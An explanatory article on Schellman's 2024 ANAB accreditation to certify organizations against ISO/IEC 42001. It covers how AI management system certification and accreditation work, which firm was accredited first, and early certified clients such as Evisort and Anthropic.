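# Schellman's 2024 ANAB accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001 AI management systems

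## What do certification and accreditation mean for an AI management system?

On 24 September 2024, the American audit firm Schellman announced that the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) had accredited it to certify organizations against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organization. An AI management system consists of the policies, roles, processes and records an organization uses to govern the AI it develops, provides or uses. Certification is a third party's written confirmation, after an audit, that the system meets the standard. Accreditation is formal confirmation that a certifying firm is competent and impartial enough to do this work. ANAB's accreditation covers Schellman's work as an auditor and is not evidence of how well or badly Schellman governs its own AI.

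Schellman, of Tampa, Florida, is an accounting firm that specializes in compliance audits. In its announcement, Schellman (2024) lists payment-card security and cloud services for the US government among the fields it assesses, and presents the new accreditation as an addition to its cybersecurity work. ANAB belongs to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit that coordinates standard-setting in the United States. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*, ANAB opened its program for the standard in January 2024.

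### What an organization must do under ISO/IEC 42001

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) gave ISO/IEC 42001 the same structure as ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, followed by annexes. An organization of any size can use the standard, whether it builds AI or only buys it.

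An organization starts by deciding what the system covers. *Documentation required for ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certifications* (2024), a checklist for clients of SIS Certifications, lists the organization's role near the top, since a company that trains a model has different things to control from one that uses a vendor's tool. The organization also records the internal and external issues that affect its AI, the people and bodies with an interest in it, and their needs. It then writes down the scope. Top management adopts an AI policy, commits to the system and assigns responsibilities.

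The organization then carries out two assessments that are easy to confuse. In the AI risk assessment, it sets criteria for which risks it will accept, identifies what could go wrong with its AI, and judges how likely and how serious each risk is. In the AI impact assessment, it examines how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. ANSI includes environmental, cultural, safety and ethical effects in this assessment. A bank that considered only its own losses could miss the harm done by a system that wrongly refuses loans, because the bank may lose very little when an applicant is badly hurt. The organization has to take the impact assessment's results into account when it assesses risk.

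It then chooses controls, the concrete measures that reduce the risks. Annex A of the standard is a reference list of them. An online index, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, counts 38 controls under nine objectives:

- AI policies
- internal organization
- resources for AI systems
- assessment of impacts
- the AI system's life cycle
- data
- information for interested parties
- use of AI systems
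- relations with third parties

The controls are mostly short and general. One is to set up a way for staff to report concerns about AI, and another is to document where the organization's data came from. An organization doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls, and it can add its own, but it must produce a statement of applicability that lists the controls it applies or excludes, with its reasons. Two certified companies can therefore have quite different sets of controls, and anyone who wants to know which controls are behind a particular certificate can ask for this statement.

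The remaining requirements keep the system running. The organization audits itself at planned intervals, using people who can judge the work impartially. Top management reviews the results and decides what to change. When someone finds a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement), the organization corrects it and deals with the cause.

The standard sets no pass mark for accuracy, bias or safety. The organization writes its own criteria, and auditors check whether it has followed a sound process for setting and applying them. This lets the same standard apply to both a hospital and a video game maker, but it also limits what anyone can infer from a certificate.

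### The chain of checks

| Who checks | What they check | Standard they check against | What a good result attests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organization | Its own AI management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | The organization believes that it meets the standard |
| A certification body, such as Schellman | The client's AI management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | The system met the standard, within a stated scope, when the auditors examined it |
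| An accreditation body, such as ANAB | The certification body | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with additions for AI | The certification body is competent and impartial enough to certify against ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Other accreditation bodies | The accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | The accreditation body does its assessments competently |

ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the general standard for firms that audit and certify management systems. ANAB assesses Schellman against it, and ANAB itself works under ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. Since 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has added requirements for firms that certify AI management systems, and ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* now lists it among the documents for applicants.

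UKAS, the British accreditation body, says it vouches for competence, impartiality and a consistent approach, and ANAB's *Artificial Intelligence* lists much the same qualities. Impartiality matters because the client pays the certification body, which therefore has a commercial reason to keep the client happy. The certification body in turn pays fees to the accreditation body, which raises a similar concern about the accreditation body's impartiality. Peer evaluation is meant to address that concern.

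ANAB is a signatory to the arrangement of the Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC), a regional association that uses peer evaluation. A team of trained APAC evaluators examines each signatory against ISO/IEC 17011 and repeats the evaluation at least every four years. Each signatory must treat an accreditation by any other signatory as equivalent to its own, within its own scope of recognition. The arrangement is meant to ease trade by sparing companies a new audit in every country where they sell.

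### Does international recognition extend to ISO/IEC 42001?

The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which ran the worldwide arrangement for management system certification in 2024, did not list ISO/IEC 42001 among the arrangement's scopes at the end of that year. IAF's *Annex 1* does list ISO 9001, ISO/IEC 27001, and scopes for anti-bribery and food safety. IAF recognized accreditation bodies at two levels, which its *Scopes* explains. Certificates under a "main scope", such as ISO/IEC 17021-1, count as "equally reliable" because the certification bodies all conform to one standard. Certificates under a "sub-scope", such as ISO 9001, count as "equivalent" because the certified organizations also conform to one standard.

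ANAB therefore had international recognition for its work with management system certifiers in general, but not for its work on AI management systems. This does not invalidate Schellman's accreditation, because ANAB can accredit firms for a standard that the arrangement does not list. The omission was not a judgment on the AI standard either, since IAF's list also lacked ISO 22301, a much older standard for business continuity.

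IAF has since closed, and on 1 January 2026 a new organization, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), took over its work and that of its sister body for laboratories, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). Under Global ACI's *Approved Resolutions* (2025), existing signatories kept the scopes that IAF and ILAC had published as of 31 December 2025. IAF's last list still had no entry for ISO/IEC 42001, so the new arrangement appears to have begun without one. Certificates may still carry the IAF mark, and ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* gives 1 January 2029 as the earliest date this is expected to end.

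Recognition has moved further at the regional level. By 20 September 2025, APAC (2025) had ISO/IEC 42001 on its list of endorsed standards, paired with ISO/IEC 42006. An accreditation body in the region can therefore seek recognition for AI management systems, but does not get it merely by being a signatory. In August 2026, ANAB's *International Recognition* listed its scopes under the global arrangement and two regional ones, including APAC's, and none of them included ISO/IEC 42001. Global ACI's members could have changed the global list when they met again in October 2026, but on the latest evidence ANAB's recognition abroad is still based on ISO/IEC 17021-1 and does not specifically cover ISO/IEC 42001.

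### What one company's certificate would mean

A hypothetical company, Pellworth, sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants by their résumés. It includes this tool in the scope of its management system but leaves out a chatbot that schedules interviews. In the risk assessment, its staff note that the model may rank people with gaps in their work history lower. In the impact assessment, they identify who those people are, such as parents who stayed home with children or people who were ill. Pellworth chooses controls for training data, testing and what it tells employers about the tool's limits, and explains in the statement of applicability why it excluded other controls.

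It sets its own criterion for bias between men and women. The share of women the tool shortlists must be at least four-fifths of the share of men. In the latest test, the tool shortlisted 30% of the men and 25% of the women, a ratio of 0.83, so it passed.

A certification body such as Schellman sends auditors, who read the documents, interview staff and take samples. For example, they might pick three updates to the model and ask to see the impact assessment, test result and release approval for each. If one update was released without testing, they record a nonconformity. Their job does not include rebuilding the model or running their own bias tests.

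If Pellworth passes, it receives a certificate naming the company, the standard, the scope and the certification body. Certificates run on a three-year cycle, with an audit every year to confirm that the system still works. An employer who reads Pellworth's certificate learns that outside auditors found a working management system behind the ranking tool. If the certificate also carries ANAB's symbol, the employer learns that ANAB has assessed the auditors' firm for this kind of work, though it has not assessed Pellworth itself.

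The employer does not learn from the certificate that the figure was 0.83, whether four-fifths was a sensible threshold, or whether applicants the tool ranks highly turn out to be good at the job. The chatbot is outside the certificate's scope. The certificate also does not establish whether the tool is lawful. BSI, a British certification body that sells audits against the standard, concedes that it "does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation".

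Because the certificate covers the management system and not the product, a certified company can build a worse tool than a company that fails the audit. Suppose the next version of Pellworth's tool scores 0.71. If Pellworth records the failure, holds back the release and assigns someone to find the cause, its management system has worked and it keeps its certificate. A competitor whose tool scores 0.95 but which keeps no record of its tests could fail the audit, even though its tool treats women better. The argument for certifying management systems is that a company that catches its own failures will tend to ship better products over time. That is plausible, but an employer who needs to know how this tool performs this year has to ask for the test results.

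Certifying the tool itself would be a different process. ANSI states that ISO/IEC 42001 "does not certify products or services". Product certifiers work under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065, and judge the product against requirements written for it. *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), a draft on the Bureau of Indian Standards website, allows a scheme for AI systems to use both product certification of the system and management system certification of its user. Schellman's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 covers only management systems.

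### Is any of this compulsory?

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding, and Pellworth could sell its tool in most places without a certificate. A certification body does not ordinarily need accreditation to issue a certificate, either. When BSI announced its accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in late 2024, it mentioned that it had certified KPMG Australia the month before, which suggests that it did not need accreditation to do so.

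So accredited and unaccredited certificates can both be in circulation. In a press item on ITWeb, *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025), BSI warns of a "wild west" of unchecked AI auditors. BSI competes with those auditors and gains from the comparison, but its point is sound, because an unaccredited firm can issue certificates without anyone outside the firm having examined how it audits.

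Governments and customers can require accreditation for their own purposes. Some governments already do in other fields. Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) acknowledges that regulations around the world refer to the old IAF and ILAC arrangements and will take time to amend. A buyer can require an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in a contract. The contract should name the standard, because a firm may be accredited for information security but not for AI. The buyer should also check a firm's claim of accreditation with the accreditation body. ANAB warns on its AI page that it has no affiliation with an organization called AQAI, and it directs anyone in doubt to its public directory of accredited firms.

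## How does a firm such as Schellman gain ANAB accreditation?

To enter ANAB's directory for ISO/IEC 42001, a certification body has to show that it can audit fairly and competently, and then audit real clients while ANAB's assessors watch. ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the requirements for the firm, and ANAB's manual sets out the procedure. The process took Schellman about eight months in 2024.

### The rules for certification bodies

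A firm does not have to certify every kind of management system that ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers, according to the edition from SIST (2015), the Slovenian standards institute. ANAB accredits firms separately for each standard. Many of the clauses in ISO/IEC 17021-1 appear in the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from NABCB, an Indian accreditation body.

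The strictest rule is that a certification body may not offer consultancy on management systems, and neither may any other part of the same legal entity or any entity it controls. An auditor who had helped design a client's system would be reviewing their own work. Where the connection is less direct, the recognized remedy is to wait two years after the certification body has done an internal audit for the client, or after a consultancy that has a relationship with the certification body has advised the client. The wait also applies to individual staff who once advised the client. For example, if a consultancy with business ties to the certification body finished helping Pellworth, the hypothetical maker of hiring software, in March 2024, the certification body would normally wait until March 2026 to certify Pellworth.

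A certification body also may not market its services as linked with a consultancy's, or suggest that hiring a particular consultancy makes certification easier or cheaper.

The firm writes its own competence criteria for each standard, technical area and job in the certification process. Before 2006, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, requirements rested largely on industry-specific qualifications, and expectations varied. A competent evaluator must watch a new auditor conduct an audit before the firm authorizes that auditor. Setting the criteria for AI was difficult in 2024 because ISO/IEC 42006, which now sets out what an AI auditor should know, was still a draft. A firm had to define much of that knowledge itself and convince ANAB that its definition was good enough.

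Schellman's *ISO 42001* (2025) describes a two-stage audit for new clients' AI management systems. In Stage 1, which usually takes a day or two, the auditors check the system's design and documents to see whether the client is ready. In Stage 2, which takes one to three weeks, they interview staff, observe the processes and collect evidence that the controls work. People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to certify.

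The yearly surveillance audits are shorter and focus on how the system operates and how the client evaluates and improves it. They also cover a sample of the Annex A controls. A full recertification audit is due in the third year after the decision, before the certificate expires. Schellman places it in "year 4", apparently because it counts the initial audit as year 1.

### ANAB's process

ANAB's *Management Systems Accreditation Manual* (2021), known as MA 5000, took effect on 6 July 2021. It was probably still in force in 2024, because ANAB sends certification bodies numbered notices, and no title in *Heads Up for Management Systems* announces a new manual between 2021 and the launch of the AI program. A later notice announces changes to how ANAB handles nonconformities, so the nonconformity deadlines given here may be out of date.

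A firm applies online in four steps. It first submits evidence that it meets several of the main requirements of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and pays a nonrefundable fee. It then buys the application for a particular standard, completes it and uploads more evidence. ANAB checks that it has assessors competent to do the work. It also announces the application on its website, and anyone can comment for 30 days.

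An assessor then reviews the firm's documents against the requirements, and the firm has 30 days to answer each round of comments. ANAB schedules assessments about 120 days ahead and confirms them only after the document review, so even a well-prepared applicant should expect to wait months.

Before the office assessment, the firm needs at least one complete client file, from the client's application through to the certification decision and a draft certificate, although it cannot yet issue ANAB-accredited certificates. It must also have audited itself, and its top management must have reviewed the results. At the office, ANAB's assessors examine whether the firm's certification system meets the requirements and works in practice.

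ANAB also watches the firm's auditors carry out a stage 1 and a stage 2 audit, preferably of the same client. It sends as many assessors as the firm sends auditors, not counting technical experts. The assessors only observe and may not make their own inquiries. If the auditors forgot to ask Pellworth for a missing bias test, the assessors could fault them afterward but could not ask Pellworth for the test themselves.

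The assessors grade a nonconformity as major if it raises significant doubt about the credibility of the firm's certificates, and otherwise as minor. The firm corrects the problem, analyzes and addresses its cause, and supplies evidence. Under the 2021 manual, it has 30 days to submit a plan and must finish by day 60 for a major nonconformity or day 90 for a minor one, unless ANAB agrees to more time. An applicant must close every nonconformity before the decision process starts.

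ANAB's assessors and staff make a recommendation, but an Accreditation Decision Subcommittee decides. Its members have access to all the assessment reports and nonconformities, and they can attach conditions. The assessments must normally fall within the 12 months before the decision. A firm can appeal against a refusal only on the ground that ANAB did not follow its procedures, and it owes ANAB's fees either way.

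Accreditation lasts up to five years. ANAB normally assesses a firm's office every 12 months and watches audits every year for each standard, unless the rule for that standard sets a different frequency. If ANAB suspends the firm, it must keep serving its certified clients but cannot issue new accredited certificates. If ANAB withdraws the accreditation, the firm must make every reasonable effort to withdraw its accredited certificates within 90 days.

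### Accreditation Rule 59

The manual covers all of ANAB's management system programs, and numbered Accreditation Rules add requirements specific to each. The rule for ISO/IEC 42001 is Rule 59, which ANSI lists among the program's requirements. Neither ANAB's description of the program nor Schellman's announcement gives the rule's terms, so it is unclear what it required in 2024.

The manual indicates that such a rule can change how often ANAB witnesses audits, divide the accreditation into technical categories, and set when a new category needs another witnessed audit. Rule 59 cannot have required firms to meet the published version of ISO/IEC 42006, which did not come out until July 2025.

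ANAB had little existing guidance to draw on for AI. Its *ISO/IEC 17021-1 Management Systems Documents*, a list that ANAB calls incomplete, includes an IAF document on how long quality and environmental audits should take and another on what an accreditation body's staff must know about information security, but no equivalent of either for AI. The Standards Council of Canada, the national accreditation body, was in the same position. According to IAF (2025), it accredited its first firm for AI management systems while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft, and used a pilot to work out what to expect of auditors and of witnessed audits.

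### Schellman's assessment

The fullest account is Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog*, which comes almost entirely from Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai. In January 2024, the month ANAB opened the program, Schellman decided to put more emphasis on AI governance. It worked with ANAB from the beginning of February until around the end of September.

Other certification bodies also sought this accreditation from the start. ANAB's record of withdrawn applications shows that DNV applied for ISO/IEC 42001 on 16 February 2024 and withdrew voluntarily that November. At some point ANSI reported that "15 applicant and ANAB-accredited certification bodies" had applied and that a few were near the end of the process. The figure counts applicants, some of which already held ANAB accreditation for other standards, and the wording suggests that no firm had yet been accredited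 for ISO/IEC 42001.

| Step | What is public about Schellman |
|---|---|
| Application | Work with ANAB began in early February 2024, but the date of the formal application is not established |
| Document review | Nothing |
| Witnessed audits | ANAB watched audits of two clients, Evisort and then StackAware |
| Office assessment | It took place after the audits |
| Nonconformities | Neither their number nor their content |
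| Decision | Schellman announced the result on 24 September 2024, but not whether there were conditions |

Most of these gaps follow from ANAB's rules. ANAB publishes a firm's contact details and scope of accreditation, and treats nearly everything else it learns about the firm as confidential. It also announces applications, but its public list shows only those still open. That list includes Schellman's application for a different standard, ISO 50001 on energy management, which was dated 18 February 2025 and still open in November 2026. The manual lets ANAB drop an application after a year, but evidently ANAB does not always do so. By comparison, the eight months for ISO/IEC 42001 was quick, especially for a brand-new standard.

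ANAB watched Schellman audit two clients, although the manual asks for a two-stage audit of one organization. Rule 59 may have required a second client, or ANAB may have wanted to observe another audit after the first, which went through several rounds of feedback and adjustment.

Evisort sells AI software for managing contracts. TrustCloud, whose compliance software Evisort used, confirms that Schellman was Evisort's auditor. Schellman's *Client Journey* (2024) reports that Evisort started from its existing systems for information security and privacy and looked for what was missing. At StackAware, which advises companies on AI risk, the auditors began work a week before the official stage 2 visit, reading evidence in shared folders and leaving questions as comments. They saved the questions that needed a demonstration for the meetings.

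Schellman almost certainly already held ANAB accreditation for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. It lists accreditation for that standard from both ANAB and UKAS among its credentials, but gives no date. The article on Evisort, published a week after the announcement, also mentions "dual accreditation" from the two bodies. This is very unlikely to refer to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard, because Accounting Today reported that Schellman was still seeking British accreditation for it.

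Schellman's existing accreditation gave it a modest head start. A firm that adds a standard can limit its internal audit and management review to that standard, and ANAB may send fewer people to assess its office. The firm must still go through the document review, the office assessment, the witnessed audits and the subcommittee's decision.

Desai also describes a disagreement with ANAB. She says the process at first required clients to make their algorithms transparent, which few companies would accept because algorithms are often trade secrets. Schellman objected, and ANAB eventually agreed. Accounting Today does not explain how an auditor should then deal with bias and hallucinations without access to proprietary information, nor does it include ANAB's account of the disagreement.

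Schellman's position looks reasonable, because an auditor can check whether Pellworth tested a release without reading its code. Still, Schellman persuaded ANAB, which was assessing it, to drop a demand that Schellman's clients would have disliked. ANAB's reasons are not public, though they would help outsiders judge the change.

The StackAware audit raises the question of whether Schellman's help amounted to banned consultancy. In Schellman's case study, StackAware's founder, Walter Haydock, says that outsiders found the format of the company's policies and procedures hard to read. This came up in a readiness review, and Schellman worked with StackAware on a solution. The case study also says that Schellman helped StackAware work out how to structure its risk register. ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows auditors to explain findings and clarify requirements. Setting up folders so that auditors can see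 the evidence is harmless, but helping to structure a risk register and then auditing it is closer to consultancy.

However, the case study is weak evidence of a breach because it is promotional and loosely written. According to the case study, StackAware chose Schellman partly for its accreditation, which Schellman could not have had yet if StackAware's audit was part of earning it. ANAB's assessors watched the audit, and Schellman had to close any nonconformity they recorded before ANAB made its accreditation decision.

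The marketing rule is also relevant to Schellman's 2025 guide, written with risk3sixty, a company that helps clients implement ISO/IEC 42001 and does internal audits for them. The guide ends by offering help from both firms, but it does not claim that risk3sixty's clients will have an easier audit. It is up to ANAB to decide during its yearly checks whether a joint article counts as linked marketing.

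### Does it matter who pays?

Because clients pay Schellman and Schellman pays ANAB, both have a financial reason to say yes.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certification body to evaluate its sources of income and demonstrate that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality. The body also has to analyze other threats to its impartiality, such as commissions for referring new clients, and consult a balanced set of interested parties about them. Under these rules, the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

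There is good evidence from environmental auditing that this arrangement can go badly wrong. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally hired and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

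The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of who pays. It also concerned compulsory audits of smoke, which a technician can re-measure. An AI management system can't be checked that way, and some companies that volunteer for ISO/IEC 42001 presumably want a demanding audit. But their customers see a certificate and have little means of telling a demanding audit from an easy one. Haydock himself warns of auditors who might "rubber stamp" a client. Evisort and StackAware both cite flexibility as a reason for choosing Schellman. That may mean only that its auditors were easy to work with, but a client who is free to choose can also avoid a strict auditor.

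Accreditation provides some of the safeguards that the Gujarat plants' usual auditors lacked. An accredited firm that passes a bad client to keep its fee risks losing the accreditation that its other clients' certificates depend on. ANAB collects its assessment fees whether or not an applicant succeeds, leaves the decision to a subcommittee, and publishes the names of firms it suspends, with the reasons. But ANAB also has a conflict of interest, because a firm that loses its accreditation stops paying for it, and firms can switch to another accreditation body.

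The larger weakness is that ANAB's checks are mostly announced, so auditors know when assessors are watching and can take more care than usual. Office assessments partly make up for this because they can include files from unobserved audits, but those files contain only what the auditors wrote down. In Gujarat, by contrast, someone went back to the plant and measured again. ANAB may make unscheduled office assessments and witness extra audits, but its manual does not require anyone to return to a certified client and repeat part of the audit.

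## Was Schellman the first, and what did its accreditation change for clients?

Schellman was almost certainly the first firm that ANAB accredited to certify AI management systems. A Korean firm gained accreditation in its own country at about the same time, possibly earlier, and other firms had been issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates since at least January 2024.

Schellman's announcement of 24 September 2024 calls the firm "the first ISO 42001 certification body accredited by ANAB", and the headline and the chief executive's statement also name ANAB. Schellman therefore did not claim to be the first accredited firm in the world, or the first to issue a certificate. A hurried reader could still infer either claim, because the announcement twice calls ISO/IEC 42001 the first global standard of its kind.

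### Testing the claim

ANAB's records would settle the narrow claim. Under its 2021 manual, ANAB publishes each new accreditation on its website, and a firm's scope of accreditation can give a separate starting date for each standard. Schellman did not say when ANAB made its decision, so 24 September is only the latest possible date for it. ANAB does not seem to have stated publicly that Schellman was first, as UKAS later did for BSI.

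The indirect evidence that Schellman was first is good, though. A-LIGN, a rival certification body, was still going through ANAB's initial assessment the day after Schellman's announcement. In an A-LIGN case study, the security manager of its client Synthesia recalls that "no firms were yet accredited" when Synthesia was looking for an auditor, apparently in early 2024. DNV applied to ANAB that February but withdrew before finishing. Any firm accredited before Schellman would have had a commercial reason to say so, and none appears to have.

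Whether Schellman was first in the world depends on when the Korea Accreditation Board (KAB), the national accreditation body, accredited a firm called Korea Management Registrar. Asia Business Daily's *SK C&C, First in Korea to Obtain 'AI Management System Certification'* reports the accreditation but does not date it. The registrar presented a certificate to SK C&C, a technology services company, on 27 September, three days after Schellman's announcement. The article implies that KAB had already accredited the registrar by then. If so, KAB acted at most three days after Schellman's announcement and could have acted weeks before it.

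Certification bodies in other countries are less likely to have been accredited before Schellman. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* gives 17 February 2025 as the programme's start date. The first known Dutch accreditations date from December 2024, and the first British one from November 2025. Canada's first came before July 2025, while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft, so it could have preceded Schellman's.

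Schellman was not the first to issue a certificate. AI Clearing, whose software tracks progress on construction sites, announced in November 2023 that the Swiss certification company SGS had certified it against the final draft of the standard. After the standard came out that December, SGS did a follow-up assessment and certified AI Clearing to the published version. The home appliance division of LG Electronics received its certificate from the Korean Standards Association on 19 January 2024 (LG Electronics, *‘책임 있는 AI 기술 활용’ 국제표준 인증 획득*, 2024), eight months before Schellman's accreditation.

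### Later accreditations

DNV and BSI first gained accreditation for AI management systems from the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA), the Dutch accreditation body. DNV gives no date in its announcement, but SamCert, a small Swedish consultancy that DNV certified, dates the accreditation to December 2024. DNV had withdrawn its ANAB application the month before, so it probably decided one accreditation was enough for now.

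BSI added UKAS in 2025 and ANAB in 2026. DEKRA (2025), Armanino and DQS (2026) have also announced accreditation by ANAB.

| Date | Certification body | Accreditation body |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2024 | Schellman | ANAB |
| By 30 September 2024 | Korea Management Registrar | KAB |
| 23 October 2024 | A-LIGN | ANAB |
| December 2024 | DNV | RvA |
| 9 December 2024 | BSI | RvA |
| 4 November 2025 | DEKRA | ANAB |
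| 17 November 2025 | BSI | UKAS |
| December 2025 | Armanino | ANAB |
| 26 February 2026 | DQS | ANAB |
| 10 March 2026 | BSI | ANAB |

Most of these dates are when the accreditations were announced, and the accreditation bodies may have made their decisions earlier. The table is also incomplete, so its count of six ANAB-accredited firms is a minimum. The current total is not established, but ANAB's *Management Systems Certification Bodies Directory* is the place to check.

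In autumn 2026, ANAB listed four open applications for ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation, from ARES International, CBIZ, ControlCase and TÜV SÜD America. ControlCase had applied in March 2025, so it had already waited about twice as long as the eight months Schellman needed.

Other organizations' claims to be first are compatible with Schellman's because they concern different accreditation bodies, combinations of bodies or types of certification. BSI (2025) announced that it was the first certification body "in the world" with UKAS accreditation for the standard. UKAS confirms that BSI was its first, though "in the world" doesn't extend the claim beyond UKAS. BSI (2026) then became the first to hold accreditation from ANAB, UKAS and RvA together. Intertek SAI Global was the first accredited by JASANZ, which covers Australia and New Zealand. TRECCERT was the first accredited by ANAB to certify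 people who implement or audit ISO/IEC 42001.

Claims to be the first certified can be wrong when they leave out a qualifier. LG Electronics had received a certificate in January, and Samsung SDS (2024) announced its own in August as the first in the Korean IT service industry, so SK C&C's claim to the first in Korea holds only if it means the first from a firm that KAB had accredited. SamCert claims in its headline to have been the first in Europe, on 18 December 2024, but Synthesia, a London company, had been certified since September. Further down, SamCert describes itself as DNV's first certified customer in Europe, which is much more believable.

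A newly accredited firm can also have very few qualified auditors. SamCert recalls that its auditor traveled from India because he was the only person at DNV worldwide approved to audit AI management systems. A buyer choosing among newly accredited firms would do better to ask how many qualified auditors each one has than which was accredited first.

### Synthesia's unaccredited certificate

An accredited certificate and an unaccredited one can come from the same audit. On 25 September 2024, A-LIGN (2024) announced that it had issued its first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, to Synthesia, whose software makes videos with AI avatars. A-LIGN did not mention that the certificate was unaccredited.

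Synthesia was more open about its certification's status. *Our journey to becoming the world's first ISO 42001-compliant AI video company* (2024) twice calls the certification "unaccredited" and explains that A-LIGN was still seeking accreditation from ANAB. An ANAB assessor had watched the whole audit, including a second stage planned to involve 18 days of audit activity. Synthesia finished that stage with no unresolved nonconformities.

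ANAB watches only a sample of each firm's audits, so it had observed this one more closely than most audits behind accredited certificates. In September, though, it had not yet decided whether to accredit Schellman. If it had refused, Synthesia would have held a certificate from a firm that had failed ANAB's assessment.

Other unaccredited certificates may have had no outside observer. KPMG Australia's certificate, which BSI (2024) announced on 16 October, may be one of them. This doesn't mean BSI's audit was poor, but a customer reading the certificate that October had to rely on BSI's general reputation.

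A-LIGN (2024) announced its ANAB accreditation on 23 October and said that its clients Synthesia and Suzy, along with other customers, would "now have accredited ISO 42001 certification". Synthesia had expected its certificate to become accredited once A-LIGN was, but ANAB's rules make that change less automatic than it sounds.

### Which earlier clients can receive the ANAB symbol?

ANAB considers a certificate accredited only if it carries the ANAB symbol. Under section 7.3 of the 2021 manual, a newly accredited firm can issue such certificates only after ANAB formally recognizes its accreditation. ANAB must also approve the firm's plan for moving earlier clients to accredited certificates.

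When an earlier client can get the symbol depends on when the firm audited it. A client does not need another audit if ANAB watched its audit and found the auditors' work satisfactory. This also appears to be true of clients the firm audited after the watched audits. A client the firm audited before the watched audits must first pass a surveillance or recertification audit held after the accreditation date.

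Suppose a certification body audits Pellworth, the hypothetical maker of hiring software, in May 2024. ANAB watches the certification body audit another company in July and accredits it on 20 September. The other company can have an accredited certificate that month, but Pellworth, although certified first, has to keep its unaccredited one until its next yearly audit, probably in the spring of 2025. If a large customer insists on an accredited certificate before then, Pellworth may lose the sale or have to ask for an earlier audit.

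The waiting rule makes sense because a firm's early audits may contain faults that ANAB's assessors later make it correct. Without the rule, a firm could certify as many clients as possible before its assessment and convert all the certificates afterward.

ANAB also forbids any certificate with its symbol from having an issue or effective date before the certifying firm's accreditation. A-LIGN therefore had to issue Synthesia a new certificate with a later date instead of adding the symbol to the September one. The manual gives no reason for the rule, but it probably exists because readers take the symbol to mean that ANAB had already approved the firm on the date shown. A backdated certificate would mislead someone checking whether Synthesia held an accredited certificate when they signed a contract in late September.

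The manual makes an exception for firms already accredited for the same standard by another body in the International Accreditation Forum's arrangement. ANAB can examine such a firm's record and let it replace its old certificates without the usual wait. Read literally, the exception would not have helped BSI in March 2026, despite its Dutch and British accreditations, unless ANAB had changed the 2021 wording by then. That wording requires the other body to belong to the arrangement for the particular standard, and the arrangement's last list did not include ISO/IEC 42001.

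A buyer should also look carefully at any certificate that covers several standards, because the accreditation symbol alone does not show that the accreditation covers all of them. In September 2024, for example, A-LIGN held accreditation for information security, privacy and business continuity, but not for AI. ANAB requires a combined certificate to make clear which standards the accreditation covers.

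### Schellman's certificates for Evisort and Anthropic

On 9 October, 15 days after Schellman announced its accreditation, TrustCloud (2024) announced that Evisort, a contract software company, had received an accredited certificate from Schellman. In TrustCloud's announcement, a Schellman principal places Evisort among the first companies worldwide with an accredited certificate. That claim is suitably cautious, since SK C&C may have received one on 27 September.

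Schellman's accreditation allowed customers to accept Evisort's certificate when their contracts required accredited certification. Customers that knew nothing about Schellman could also rely on ANAB's assessment of the firm.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was also an early client. Anthropic (2025) announced its accredited certification on 13 January 2025 and named Schellman Compliance, LLC, as the issuer. The legal name matters to anyone checking the accreditation because the Schellman brand covers two companies. TrustCloud explains that Schellman & Company, LLC, is the accounting firm, while Schellman Compliance, LLC, does certification work and is not a licensed accounting firm.

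Anthropic describes the certification as independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks from its AI. It lists policies for designing and deploying AI, testing and monitoring, information for users, and assigned responsibilities. Its announcement does not state the certificate's scope. An Anthropic help page lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API, and directs users of consumer products to a different page. This suggests that the certificate covers the commercial products, but it does not show whether the certificate also covers consumer products or the training of new models.

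The exact scope should be on the certificate, which Anthropic makes available through its Trust Center. Anyone can also look up a Schellman client by name, certificate number or standard in Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory*. The directory is useful for checking an older announcement, because the certificate may have lapsed or its scope may have changed since then.

Anthropic's announcement also says the company hopes the certification will reassure its partners and the public that it is committed to AI safety. The certification can only partly do this, because an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can approve the company's process for assessing risks without judging how dangerous its models are.

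## What did ISO/IEC 42006 add in 2025?

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets minimum qualifications for auditors and a method for deciding how long an audit should take. It also tightens the rules on consultancy and outsourcing. ANAB had accredited Schellman about ten months earlier, before any published standard set out what a competent AI auditor should know.

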